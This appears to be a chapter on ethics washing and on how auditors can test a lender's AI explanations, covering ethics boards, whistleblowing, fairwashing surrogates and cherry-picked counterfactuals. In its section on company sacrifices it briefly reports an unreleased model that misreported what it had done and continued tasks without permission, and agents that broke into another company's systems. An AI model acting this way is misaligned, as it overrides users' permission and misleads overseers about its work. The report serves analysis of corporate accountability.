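| Power | Who can overrule it? | Only the board of directors, in writing | The manager whose project it is reviewing |
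| Power | What would stop if it closed? | No new model could go live | The ethics newsletter |
| Capacity | How do its staff and budget compare with its task? | It reviews every model before launch and once a year after that | Four people cover 600 models |
| Capacity | Who can dismiss its members? | The board, for stated causes | The head of lending, at any time |
| Capacity | May current and former staff criticise the bank? | Yes, and their contracts say so | Only with the press office's permission |

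A good press office can write a fluent answer to any of these questions, so the auditor should ask for supporting documents, such as the ethics office's charter, its budget and the minutes of meetings where it refused something.

Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on an obligation to answer critical questions about them in good faith. If it fails to answer, they say, outsiders have a reason to believe it is ethics washing, though they allow that other evidence can defeat this reason. A company that has never advertised its ethics hasn't taken on this obligation, so its silence may show nothing.

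Counting a company's silence against it seems fair when the question is specific and the company has had time to reply. It is less fair to a small firm that receives forty questionnaires a month, or to one whose lawyers have forbidden comment during a court case. It also favors companies that have staff to answer letters. An auditor can reduce both problems by asking for one existing document instead of a long written answer.

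### How a powerful office can still serve ethics washing

An office can pass the test and still leave the company's promises unkept. Biddle and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

The office may have too few resources. Our bank's four reviewers might be able to block any launch but have time to examine only 40 of the 600 models. If the bank advertises that it reviews its AI for fairness, the claim is true of one model in fifteen.

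The company may also follow its own rules except when they are inconvenient. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it and described the test as small. People who skip such a review may sincerely believe the product is safe, but the review exists partly because they can be wrong.

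In the worst case, the people the office should restrain take control of it. Biddle and colleagues imagine an office that makes sure researchers get informed consent from their subjects but also uses its power to cover up misconduct. Our bank's office might check the tone of every refusal letter while helping to keep a finding about postcodes from the supervisor. An auditor who looked only at the office's power would rate it highly. The auditor would also need access to complaints the office closed and to the people who made them.

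### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply its AI principles to hard cases such as face recognition. Its eight members included Luciano Floridi, who coined the term "ethics bluewashing". They were unpaid and were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations.

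More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Other critics objected to a member who ran a drone company. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council. The company said the council could not function as intended in the current environment, and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

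Biddle and colleagues use the council as their main example of a symbolic office. It would not have been central, since it could not have influenced most decisions by meeting four times a year, and closing it delayed no projects. It doesn't appear to have helped Google cope with any uncertainty either. It is harder to say whether Google could easily have replaced its members, because some had rare expertise, though Google evidently felt able to do without them.

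The council never met, so this is a judgement on its design. Google had advertised it as a way to deal with the company's hardest ethical questions, but nothing in the design obliged Google even to reply to the council's advice. A defender could say that advisers without a veto sometimes persuade, and that the critics ended the experiment before anyone could learn whether these ones would have. Still, the employees who signed the petition, who fit the description of people a company needs to keep, had more influence over Google that week than the council was ever likely to have.

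### Bodies that companies overruled or closed

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with a better record. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned. Smith said that the drone was still an idea, far from being a product, that he had wanted to start a public discussion, and that it was unfortunate the members had left before Axon could address their questions. He paused the project. An auditor in 2019 could have cited a real change that followed the board's advice, but Smith's announcement in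 2022 showed that the chief executive could overrule the board.

Microsoft's case is less clear. In March 2023, during wider job cuts, it laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in 2022 had left it with seven. Microsoft was then rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. The company pointed out that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the business. That could be true, and specialists inside product teams may achieve more than a separate unit. An auditor would want to know which of them could delay a product and whether any had. Microsoft closed the team easily, which suggests that the team was not central.

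A team that has to ask for each share of a resource does not control it, even if the company has publicly promised it that resource. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups. The promise had more than three years left to run and set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could dissolve the team without missing a deadline.

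Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that ethicists, algorithm auditors and similar specialists held 58 per cent of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 and 8 per cent in 2025, while technical compliance roles came to dominate. She describes a field that has largely evaporated, but the percentages alone can't establish that, because the specialists' share could fall even if their numbers didn't, provided the total number of jobs grew. The shift also doesn't necessarily mean that the people responsible for ethics have less power. A compliance officer who can cite a law may find it easier to stop a launch than an ethicist who can cite only a principle.

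*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on 26 interviews, also describes ethics staff with little formal authority over products. They made progress by presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control, but concerns that fit neither description tend to be left out.

### What engineers say about their own work

Most decisions about an AI system never reach an ethics office, because engineers make them. For *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis.

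Their central category is "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and they report that it fitted every participant, whatever their experience, speciality or employer. The engineers knew about harms and wanted to prevent them, but could not. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily named inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain, and many described safeguards they would have liked to add. One participant considered all the concerns valid but said, "I think none of them get raised."

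Vlasceanu and her colleagues identify five mechanisms that keep engineers' concerns from affecting the outcome. The examples here apply them to our bank.

- **Responsibility fragmentation.** Each engineer works on one layer of the system, often far from the people it affects. The one who prepares the payment data never sees a refusal letter.
- **Compliance displacement.** Tools and checklists take the place of judgement. The team ticks "explanation generated" and nobody reads the explanation.
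- **Incentive misalignment.** Leaders reward speed over rigour, so an engineer who spends a month testing whether the explanations are true has less to show at her annual review.
- **Financial displacement.** Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation over the years.
- **Institutional skill mismatch.** The bank expects engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training, such as which reason an applicant most needs to hear.

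The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", which is symbolic compliance seen from the inside: governance tools make an organisation look responsible without making it so. Jay says this is not a story about bad companies or bad engineers, which fits Crilly and colleagues' finding that a gap between policy and practice can open without anyone planning it.

The university's announcement lists the engineers' sectors but not how many engineers took part. Engineers describing their own conduct may also prefer an account in which they care and their employer stops them. Because the central category fitted everyone, the study can't show which kinds of company do better. The researchers plan a larger survey.

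They conclude that giving engineers more ethics training will not fix the problem. This seems to conflict with their fifth mechanism, a lack of training. They would probably answer that companies should put people who already have the training on engineers' teams, since they recommend interdisciplinary teams along with changes to incentives. Even so, the interviews show only that engineers think training would not be enough.

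An earlier study gives the main finding some support, in that specialists hired to deal with ethics met many of the same obstacles as the engineers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on ethics in technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in firms organised around product launches, had trouble expressing ethics in the metrics their firms rewarded, and lost their contacts each time the company reorganised. Those who raised problems bore the risk personally.

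A survey with a more dramatic number deserves less weight. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When giving reasons, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing company shares. Movchan Agency ran the survey and published it on its own blog. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the headline claim that 82 per cent stayed silent on safety is too strong.

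### When a company gives something up

If a company can make promises and set up an ethics office with little sacrifice, an auditor can look for decisions that required it to give up money or time. Such a decision is evidence of commitment to the extent that a company that didn't mean its promises would have refused to make it.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety concerns. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But the company's own researchers found in testing that it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and that it would continue with a task without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,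 said it did worse than its predecessor in both respects. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the day the news broke.

Biddle and colleagues tell investigators to look for this kind of refusal, with a date, a named product and stated reasons. It is still unclear whether the safety staff could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back, since customers don't want software that misreports its own work. In July its agents had broken into another company's systems, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's remark that this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The cancellation probably cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

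Anthropic made its sacrifice two months later, on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

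*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast of how much the six-week delay will slow AI. The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo leads. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. His group wants a much longer pause, but it gives Anthropic more credit for a second measure, a trial rule that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates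 that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figure is not independent support.

The six weeks are what Anthropic gives up against its rivals, which bears on whether it is sincere, while the three days are how much time everyone else gains from the delay. A company can make a real sacrifice that achieves little, which would be means–ends decoupling without any pretence. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, though, so the best check would be whether those had improved by January.

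The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and that it was facing mounting criticism from safety advocates who had once been its allies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that it had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier. Amodei (2026) himself says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. The delay can be sincere and still benefit the company, but those benefits make it weaker evidence of how the company will act when doing the right thing doesn't benefit it.

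Outsiders also can't easily confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November. Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and in February it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

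### Staff who speak out

Employees are often the only people who can say whether an ethics office's refusals were upheld or a delay was real, so what happens to those who speak is also evidence. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She had set conditions for staying, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Google also said the paper ignored relevant research. On either account, a co-leader of an ethics team could not publish a paper criticizing a technology important to the company.

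Contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released most former employees from the promise.

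The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

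Staff now speak more openly about the industry in general. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. But it is safer to call for government action than to say that one's own employer has broken a promise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control, but they spoke as sources rather than signing a statement. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London object to legally binding limits on what they may say.

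Part of what the 2024 letter asked for is now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and keep them informed about what happens to their reports. The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since August 2026.

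These newer rules do little for an employee of our bank who discovers that its refusal letters hide the role of the postcode. SB 53 does not apply to her, because the bank builds no frontier models and an unfair loan decision is not a catastrophe as the statute defines it. She may have better protection under older law. The EU directive already covers breaches of data protection rules, and a 2010 American statute protects employees of lenders who report violations of consumer finance law. But these laws can help her only if she knows they exist and believes they would work. An auditor can ask to see the agreement the bank has departing employees sign, and check whether it plainly states that they may talk to a regulator.

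## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

An auditor who can collect enough of a bank's decisions can test the explanations in its refusal letters herself, without waiting for an employee to reveal that the bank is hiding the role of the postcode. Some tests need access to the model, while others need only a large number of applications.

### A close match can hide an unfair model

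Suppose our bank shows the auditor a simple surrogate for its lending model and quotes a high fidelity. As a formula:

fidelity = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[s(x) = m(x)]

Here N is the number of applicants, m(x) is the model's decision on applicant x, and s(x) is the surrogate's. The square bracket is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't, so the formula gives the share of applicants on whom they agree.

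The auditor also wants to know whether the bank treats men and women alike. A common measure is the demographic-parity gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

gap = |P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)|

A large gap is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt. Other measures allow for some of these differences by, for example, comparing only the men and women who repaid their loans.

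Now suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply. (The figures are invented.)

| | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Model approves, surrogate refuses | Model refuses, surrogate approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men | 300 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| 500 women | 200 | 250 | 0 | 50 |

The model approves 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The surrogate matches the model's decision in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 90 per cent, yet it approves half of each group. Anyone who saw only the surrogate and its fidelity would conclude that the bank treats men and women equally.

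The last two columns show that the surrogate's mistakes all turn approvals into refusals for men and refusals into approvals for women. A surrogate built honestly also makes mistakes, but they should fall in both directions within each group. If it had made 25 mistakes of each kind in each group, its fidelity would still be 90 per cent, and it would approve 300 men and 200 women, as the model does.

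The auditor has to count the disagreements by direction as well as by group. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal to compare a surrogate's fidelity across groups, since a large difference can be a sign of manipulation. In this example that comparison would show no difference, because fidelity is 90 per cent for both men and women.

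Small groups are easier to misrepresent. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were women, and the model approved 540 of the 900 men and 40 of the women, a surrogate could remove the same 20-point gap by approving 20 more women, and its fidelity would still be 98 per cent. A fidelity figure means little unless the bank also reports how many people were in each group.

Fairwashing of this kind works on real data. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues used American census records to obtain a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.908. The surrogate's gap between men and women was 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13.

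### How fair could a faithful-looking surrogate be?

An auditor might still hope to catch a misleading surrogate by measuring its fidelity to the model. If the bank had fitted the surrogate to one group of complainants, it might match the model less well for other people, or stop matching when the bank updated the model. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested both ideas in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets: census incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, offenders in Florida and credit card customers in Taiwan.

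Neither idea was reliable. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the model still matched it in more than 81 per cent of cases on the offender records and in more than 90 per cent on the other three. They were about as faithful for people outside the original group. Many also matched models they had not been fitted to. On the census records, one surrogate agreed with its own model in 95 per cent of cases and with three other kinds of model in 93 to 95 per cent. A large drop in fidelity would still be suspicious, but most of the misleading surrogates showed no such drop.

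The researchers therefore proposed that the auditor set a minimum fidelity, say 90 per cent, and measure the risk by finding the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates of a given type that reach it. Suppose our bank's model has a gap of 20 points. If the surrogates that pass have gaps from 0 to 25 points, the bank could have chosen almost any result it liked, so a small gap in the one it published is no evidence of fairness. If they all have gaps between 17 and 22 points, the bank can't use a passing surrogate of that type to understate its gap by more than 3 points.

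The range was wider on the census records than on the offender records, which fits the earlier finding that fairwashing was easier on the census records. A wide range shows only that the bank could have misled people, since an honest bank may face the same range. It is also odd to use this measure on a single bank, because the auditor needs the model's decisions to calculate it and could use them to work out the model's own gap. The range seems more useful to a regulator deciding whether to accept surrogates as evidence of fairness at all.

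### Two applicants who differ in one respect

Most people who receive an explanation have no access to the model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to a woman turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer refuses her because of her skin colour but blames her white shoes. His explanation fits everything she can see, since her shoes are white and he did refuse her. But if he then lets in someone else with white shoes, she knows that the shoes were not the reason.

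The same test works on software. The auditor divides the inputs into legitimate ones, such as debt and income, and ones the bank should not use or does not want to admit using, such as sex. She then looks for two applicants who have the same legitimate inputs but receive different decisions, which Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. A system that used only the legitimate inputs would treat both applicants alike, so a single pair refutes the claim that the system used only those inputs. They also prove that if any decision depends on one of the other inputs, at least one incoherent pair exists.

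Our bank, for example, told an applicant that it refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40 per cent of income. If it lends to someone with the same income, debt, payment record and years in the job but a different postcode, it does not follow the rule it gave her.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a person who deals with a system remotely can never verify one explanation of one decision, however clear it is. For example, a refused applicant can't tell whether the system used a discriminatory rule or an innocent one, because either could produce the same refusal and the applicant has no second case to compare. Someone who clicks on Facebook's "Why am I seeing this" button next to an advertisement is usually in the same position. Earlier research had found those explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

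The paired test works best when the bank has stated its reason as a rule. If the bank had written only that debt was the main factor, it could reply that something else outweighed debt in the other case. The auditor should also submit both applications on the same day, in case the bank changes its model or its cut-off in between.

The choice of legitimate inputs matters most. If the auditor accepts the postcode as legitimate, she will give both applicants the same one and not discover that the bank uses postcodes to avoid lending to an ethnic minority. She could run the test twice, once holding the postcode fixed and once varying it, and ask the bank to justify any difference between the results.

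### How many pairs are enough

To see how often such pairs occur, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the records of 1,000 bank customers in the public German Credit data set. They treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the forbidden inputs with those of the other 49 in turn and checked whether the network's decision changed. When they replaced all four inputs together, the decision changed in 4.25 per cent of cases on average.

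An auditor can use a rate like this to plan her test. If p is the chance that one pair exposes the system, the chance that n pairs all fail to do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have confidence c of finding at least one incoherent pair, she needs that chance to be no more than 1 − c, which gives

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 4.25 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, this is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.9575), or 106.04, so she needs 107 pairs. The paper gives 160 for 99 per cent confidence, but that number fits 99.9 per cent, and so do its other four. (It also seems to have swapped the counts for employment and age.) The formula gives these sample sizes for the rates in the experiment:

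| Inputs replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

The auditor has to assume a rate before she starts, but the rates varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 points for all four inputs. A network one standard deviation below the average would change only 1.12 per cent of its decisions, so she would need 409 pairs. If she tests 107 pairs and finds no changed decisions, she can be fairly sure that the rate is below 4.25 per cent, but she can't say that the bank never discriminates.

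Severe discrimination is much easier to find. Suppose the bank would approve 60 per cent of a batch of applications if they came from men and 40 per cent of the same applications if they came from women, and would never approve a woman while refusing a man with the same application. One pair in five would then get different decisions, so testing 21 pairs would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair.

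Sending the applications may be the hardest part. A bank can limit how many each person submits, or block an account that keeps sending near-copies of the same application. Invented applicants with unlikely combinations of age and employment may also reveal the auditor. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their results, and mention researchers who ran 43 Uber accounts at once to study the company's surge pricing. The two also hope for cryptographic methods that would let a provider prove that its explanations are genuine.

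### True explanations that hide the important one

A bank can also mislead people without saying anything false. Hinns and colleagues give the example of Bob, who decides on loans with a model that uses income, gender and years worked. He refuses Alice a loan, and she asks why. Bob generates several counterfactual explanations and sends her one, saying that she would have got the loan if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked for two more years. He does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds.

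Everything Bob wrote was true, so his letter would pass the accuracy test in the pledge we rewrote for our bank. But Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes. The explanation about gender needed one change and the one he sent needed two, so by his own standard he should have sent the one about gender.

The paper's definition of cherry-picking generalises this. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first among all the explanations that the provider's models and methods would produce for the same person. The ranking uses a fixed criterion and a rule for breaking ties. The definition depends on the criterion, but without one there is no fact about which of several true explanations the provider should have sent.

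A provider that has not committed to a criterion for ranking explanations can choose one after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues imagine a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros and is refused a loan. She would have got it with two changes, if she had been a man and earned 28,000. She would also have got it with three, if she had been 31, had a permanent job and earned 26,000. Ranking by fewest changes puts the explanation involving gender first, but ranking by shortest distance, with each input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, puts the other first (1.025 against 1.044). Both criteria are standard, so the provider can defend either explanation.

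### What auditors could detect

Hinns and colleagues then tried to catch a provider that avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. They used census records and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random, and considered three levels of access to the provider's procedure.

With full access, the auditor has the code, the model, the stated criterion and the random seeds, which are the numbers that make a program repeat the same random choices. She can rerun everything and check whether each explanation ranks first by the stated criterion. Ten cases were enough to disprove the provider's claim that it chose the explanation with the shortest distance. Its claim to choose the one with the fewest changes held in the first ten cases, but checking 100 turned up eight where it was false. At that rate of 8 per cent, the auditor needs 56 cases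 to be 99 per cent confident of detecting the cherry-picking, according to the formula for paired tests. A sample of ten would miss it about 43 per cent of the time.

With a perfect match, the auditor can confirm that the declared procedure produces the explanation, but the provider may still have tried ten other procedures first without disclosing them.

An auditor with partial access, who lacks the seeds or the model itself, for example, can only look for signs that the explanations are worse than they should be. In 25 of the researchers' 100 comparisons between an honest and a cherry-picking provider, each averaged over the same 500 people, the cherry-picked explanations needed fewer changes than the honest ones, even though a provider that rules out some explanations would be expected to end up with ones that need more. Measures of how realistic the explanations were, and how close to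 the original case, didn't separate the two providers either, because changing the seeds often made more difference than the cherry-picking.

In the third case, the auditor has only the explanations, as when refused applicants or a journalist collect letters from the same bank. The auditor can then almost never detect false explanations, unless the bank claims to use a very simple model. Suppose the bank says it uses a points table, but its letters tell men to earn more and women to earn less. A table that adds points for income and points for gender cannot produce both kinds of letter, so the bank must be using something else.

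These experiments relied heavily on one program and one set of records, and another search method might vary less from run to run. But a provider can leave attempts undisclosed whatever program it uses, so the paper's main advice is to constrain the provider beforehand instead of trying to catch it afterwards.

In practice, our bank could deposit its explanation specification with the ombudsman before it sends its first letter. The specification would name the model version, the program that generates explanations, the seeds, the number of attempts the program may make, the ranking criterion and the rule for ties. The auditor could then rerun the program for a sample of letters and treat any difference as a breach. Hinns and colleagues would go further and have regulators agree on one specification for a whole field, such as banking, so that no bank could pick one that suited it.

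Someone still has to read the specification critically. A bank could declare in advance that its explanations never mention gender, for the respectable reason that a woman can't act on being told she should have been a man. Bob's letter would then comply with the specification, but Alice still wouldn't learn that he had discriminated against her. One set of explanations may not be able to both show people what they can change and reveal discrimination. It would be safer to let the letters concentrate on changes people can make, and to test for discrimination separately.

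### A metric that recognised false explanations

Other researchers have been looking for a way to measure whether a feature attribution is genuine. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested one such measure, called AXE. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside.) AXE is based on the idea that if an explanation identifies the inputs that mattered, those inputs should be enough to predict the model's decision.

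Suppose our bank says debt was the most important input in an applicant's refusal. AXE finds the applicants whose debts are closest to hers, ignoring everything else about them, and predicts that the model made the same decision for her as for most of them. It repeats this for every applicant, using whichever input the bank named for that person. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the bank really decides by postcode, people with similar debts will have received different decisions, and the score will be low.

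The researchers tested AXE on models that decided entirely by sex or race, but that someone had manipulated so that two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, would point to a harmless input instead. In all ten combinations of model and data, which covered credit and criminal justice, AXE scored the true explanation (0.955 to 1) higher than the false one (0.68 to 0.765). One older metric failed in three of the ten combinations and another failed in seven. Both older metrics alter a person's inputs and measure how the model's output changes, so their scores depend on how the model treats people who don't exist, whereas AXE uses only real records.

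This is a promising result for a narrow problem. The researchers tested one known kind of manipulation, wrote the competing explanations by hand, and used models that relied on a single forbidden input, though few banks would have a model that decides by sex alone. An explanation can also score well on AXE by citing inputs that predict the decision, whether or not the model used them. In a city where postcode closely follows ethnicity, an explanation that wrongly cited postcode might score nearly as well as a true one that cited ethnicity. An auditor could treat a low score as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't accept a high score as proof that the explanation is true.

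### Whether to explain such models at all

Some researchers think this testing tests the wrong thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between situations where people's interests align and those where they conflict. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want correct diagnoses, so the company has good reason to make its explanations as helpful as it can. A bank and a loan applicant it has refused have opposed interests. If she can use the explanation to challenge the decision, the bank has a reason to give her one that she can't challenge.

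The bank would have many explanations to choose from. When the researchers applied four methods to the same prediction about the same person, they got different answers about which inputs mattered. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while a counterfactual method ranked capital gains first. In the German Credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They also trained one model on breast cancer records and another on the same records with random diagnoses. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second had learned nothing, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

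Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so no examiner can say which explanation is correct. That seems right, but an auditor can often rule out some explanations without being able to certify the ones that remain. A model that never receives the postcode cannot have refused anyone directly because of it, and a pair of decisions that conflicts with a stated rule can show that the rule is false even if nobody can give the complete explanation.

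Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an examiner can check whether explanations have anything to do with the decisions only if she can submit cases to the model. If she can do that, she can test the model for discrimination directly and no longer needs the explanations. Likewise, the data that would expose a misleading surrogate would also reveal the model's own gap.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that no explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly, because a fair and an unfair model can produce identical explanations. Their proof uses an unfair model that behaves fairly on the cases the auditor tests and unfairly on the cases it handles in use. An auditor can make this harder by drawing her test cases from real applications, which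 the model can't easily recognise as tests. But she can't test every possible applicant, so a clean result still doesn't certify that the model reasons fairly. AXE's perfect score doesn't contradict this, because the manipulations AXE caught were of a kind its makers already knew about.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that a person can read. For our bank, that would mean going back to the points table. The table could still be unfair, for instance by subtracting points for certain postcodes, but the applicant and the supervisor would see the subtraction. Popoola and Sheppard also judge that readable models can meet more of their conditions for fair explanations than methods such as SHAP and LIME.

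The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Bordt and colleagues happened to train both simple and complex models. On the German Credit records, a complex model was right 76 per cent of the time and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a points table does, was right 74 per cent of the time. On records of diabetes patients, the figures were 74 and 71 per cent. These are small public data sets, and two percentage points could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. Still, a bank that says it needs several hundred decision trees should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose without them. Bordt and colleagues also caution that they knew of no research on how well readable models hold up when the provider has something to hide.

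Those who defend post-hoc explanations say that they can be useful without being complete. Bordt and colleagues accept this for debugging and scientific discovery, where the people who produce the explanations also want them to be right. An engineer who sees that a loan model gives great weight to the applicant's file number has found a bug, even if the exact weight is wrong. The dispute is about people like Alice. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell have argued that explanations should help people understand, contest and alter decisions, and that counterfactuals can do this without opening up the model. (Wachter and Russell also worked on AXE.)

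Alice's case supports both sides. Bob's explanation told her how to get the loan, and it worked. But she lost two years because of it, and the explanation left out the one fact that would have given her grounds for a complaint. So the defence is fairly convincing for recourse, as long as someone checks that the recommended change would lead to approval. It is much weaker for discrimination, which a provider has a strong incentive to leave out of an explanation.

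The argument that explanations are redundant also applies only to an examiner who has access to the model. A refused applicant doesn't, and without a letter she would have nothing to contest. The letter gives her a definite statement from the bank, which she can compare with other people's letters or take to an ombudsman. It can also reveal a mistake, such as a wrong figure for her debt, which she can ask the bank to correct whatever else went into the decision.

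## Testing the reasons that language models give for their own answers

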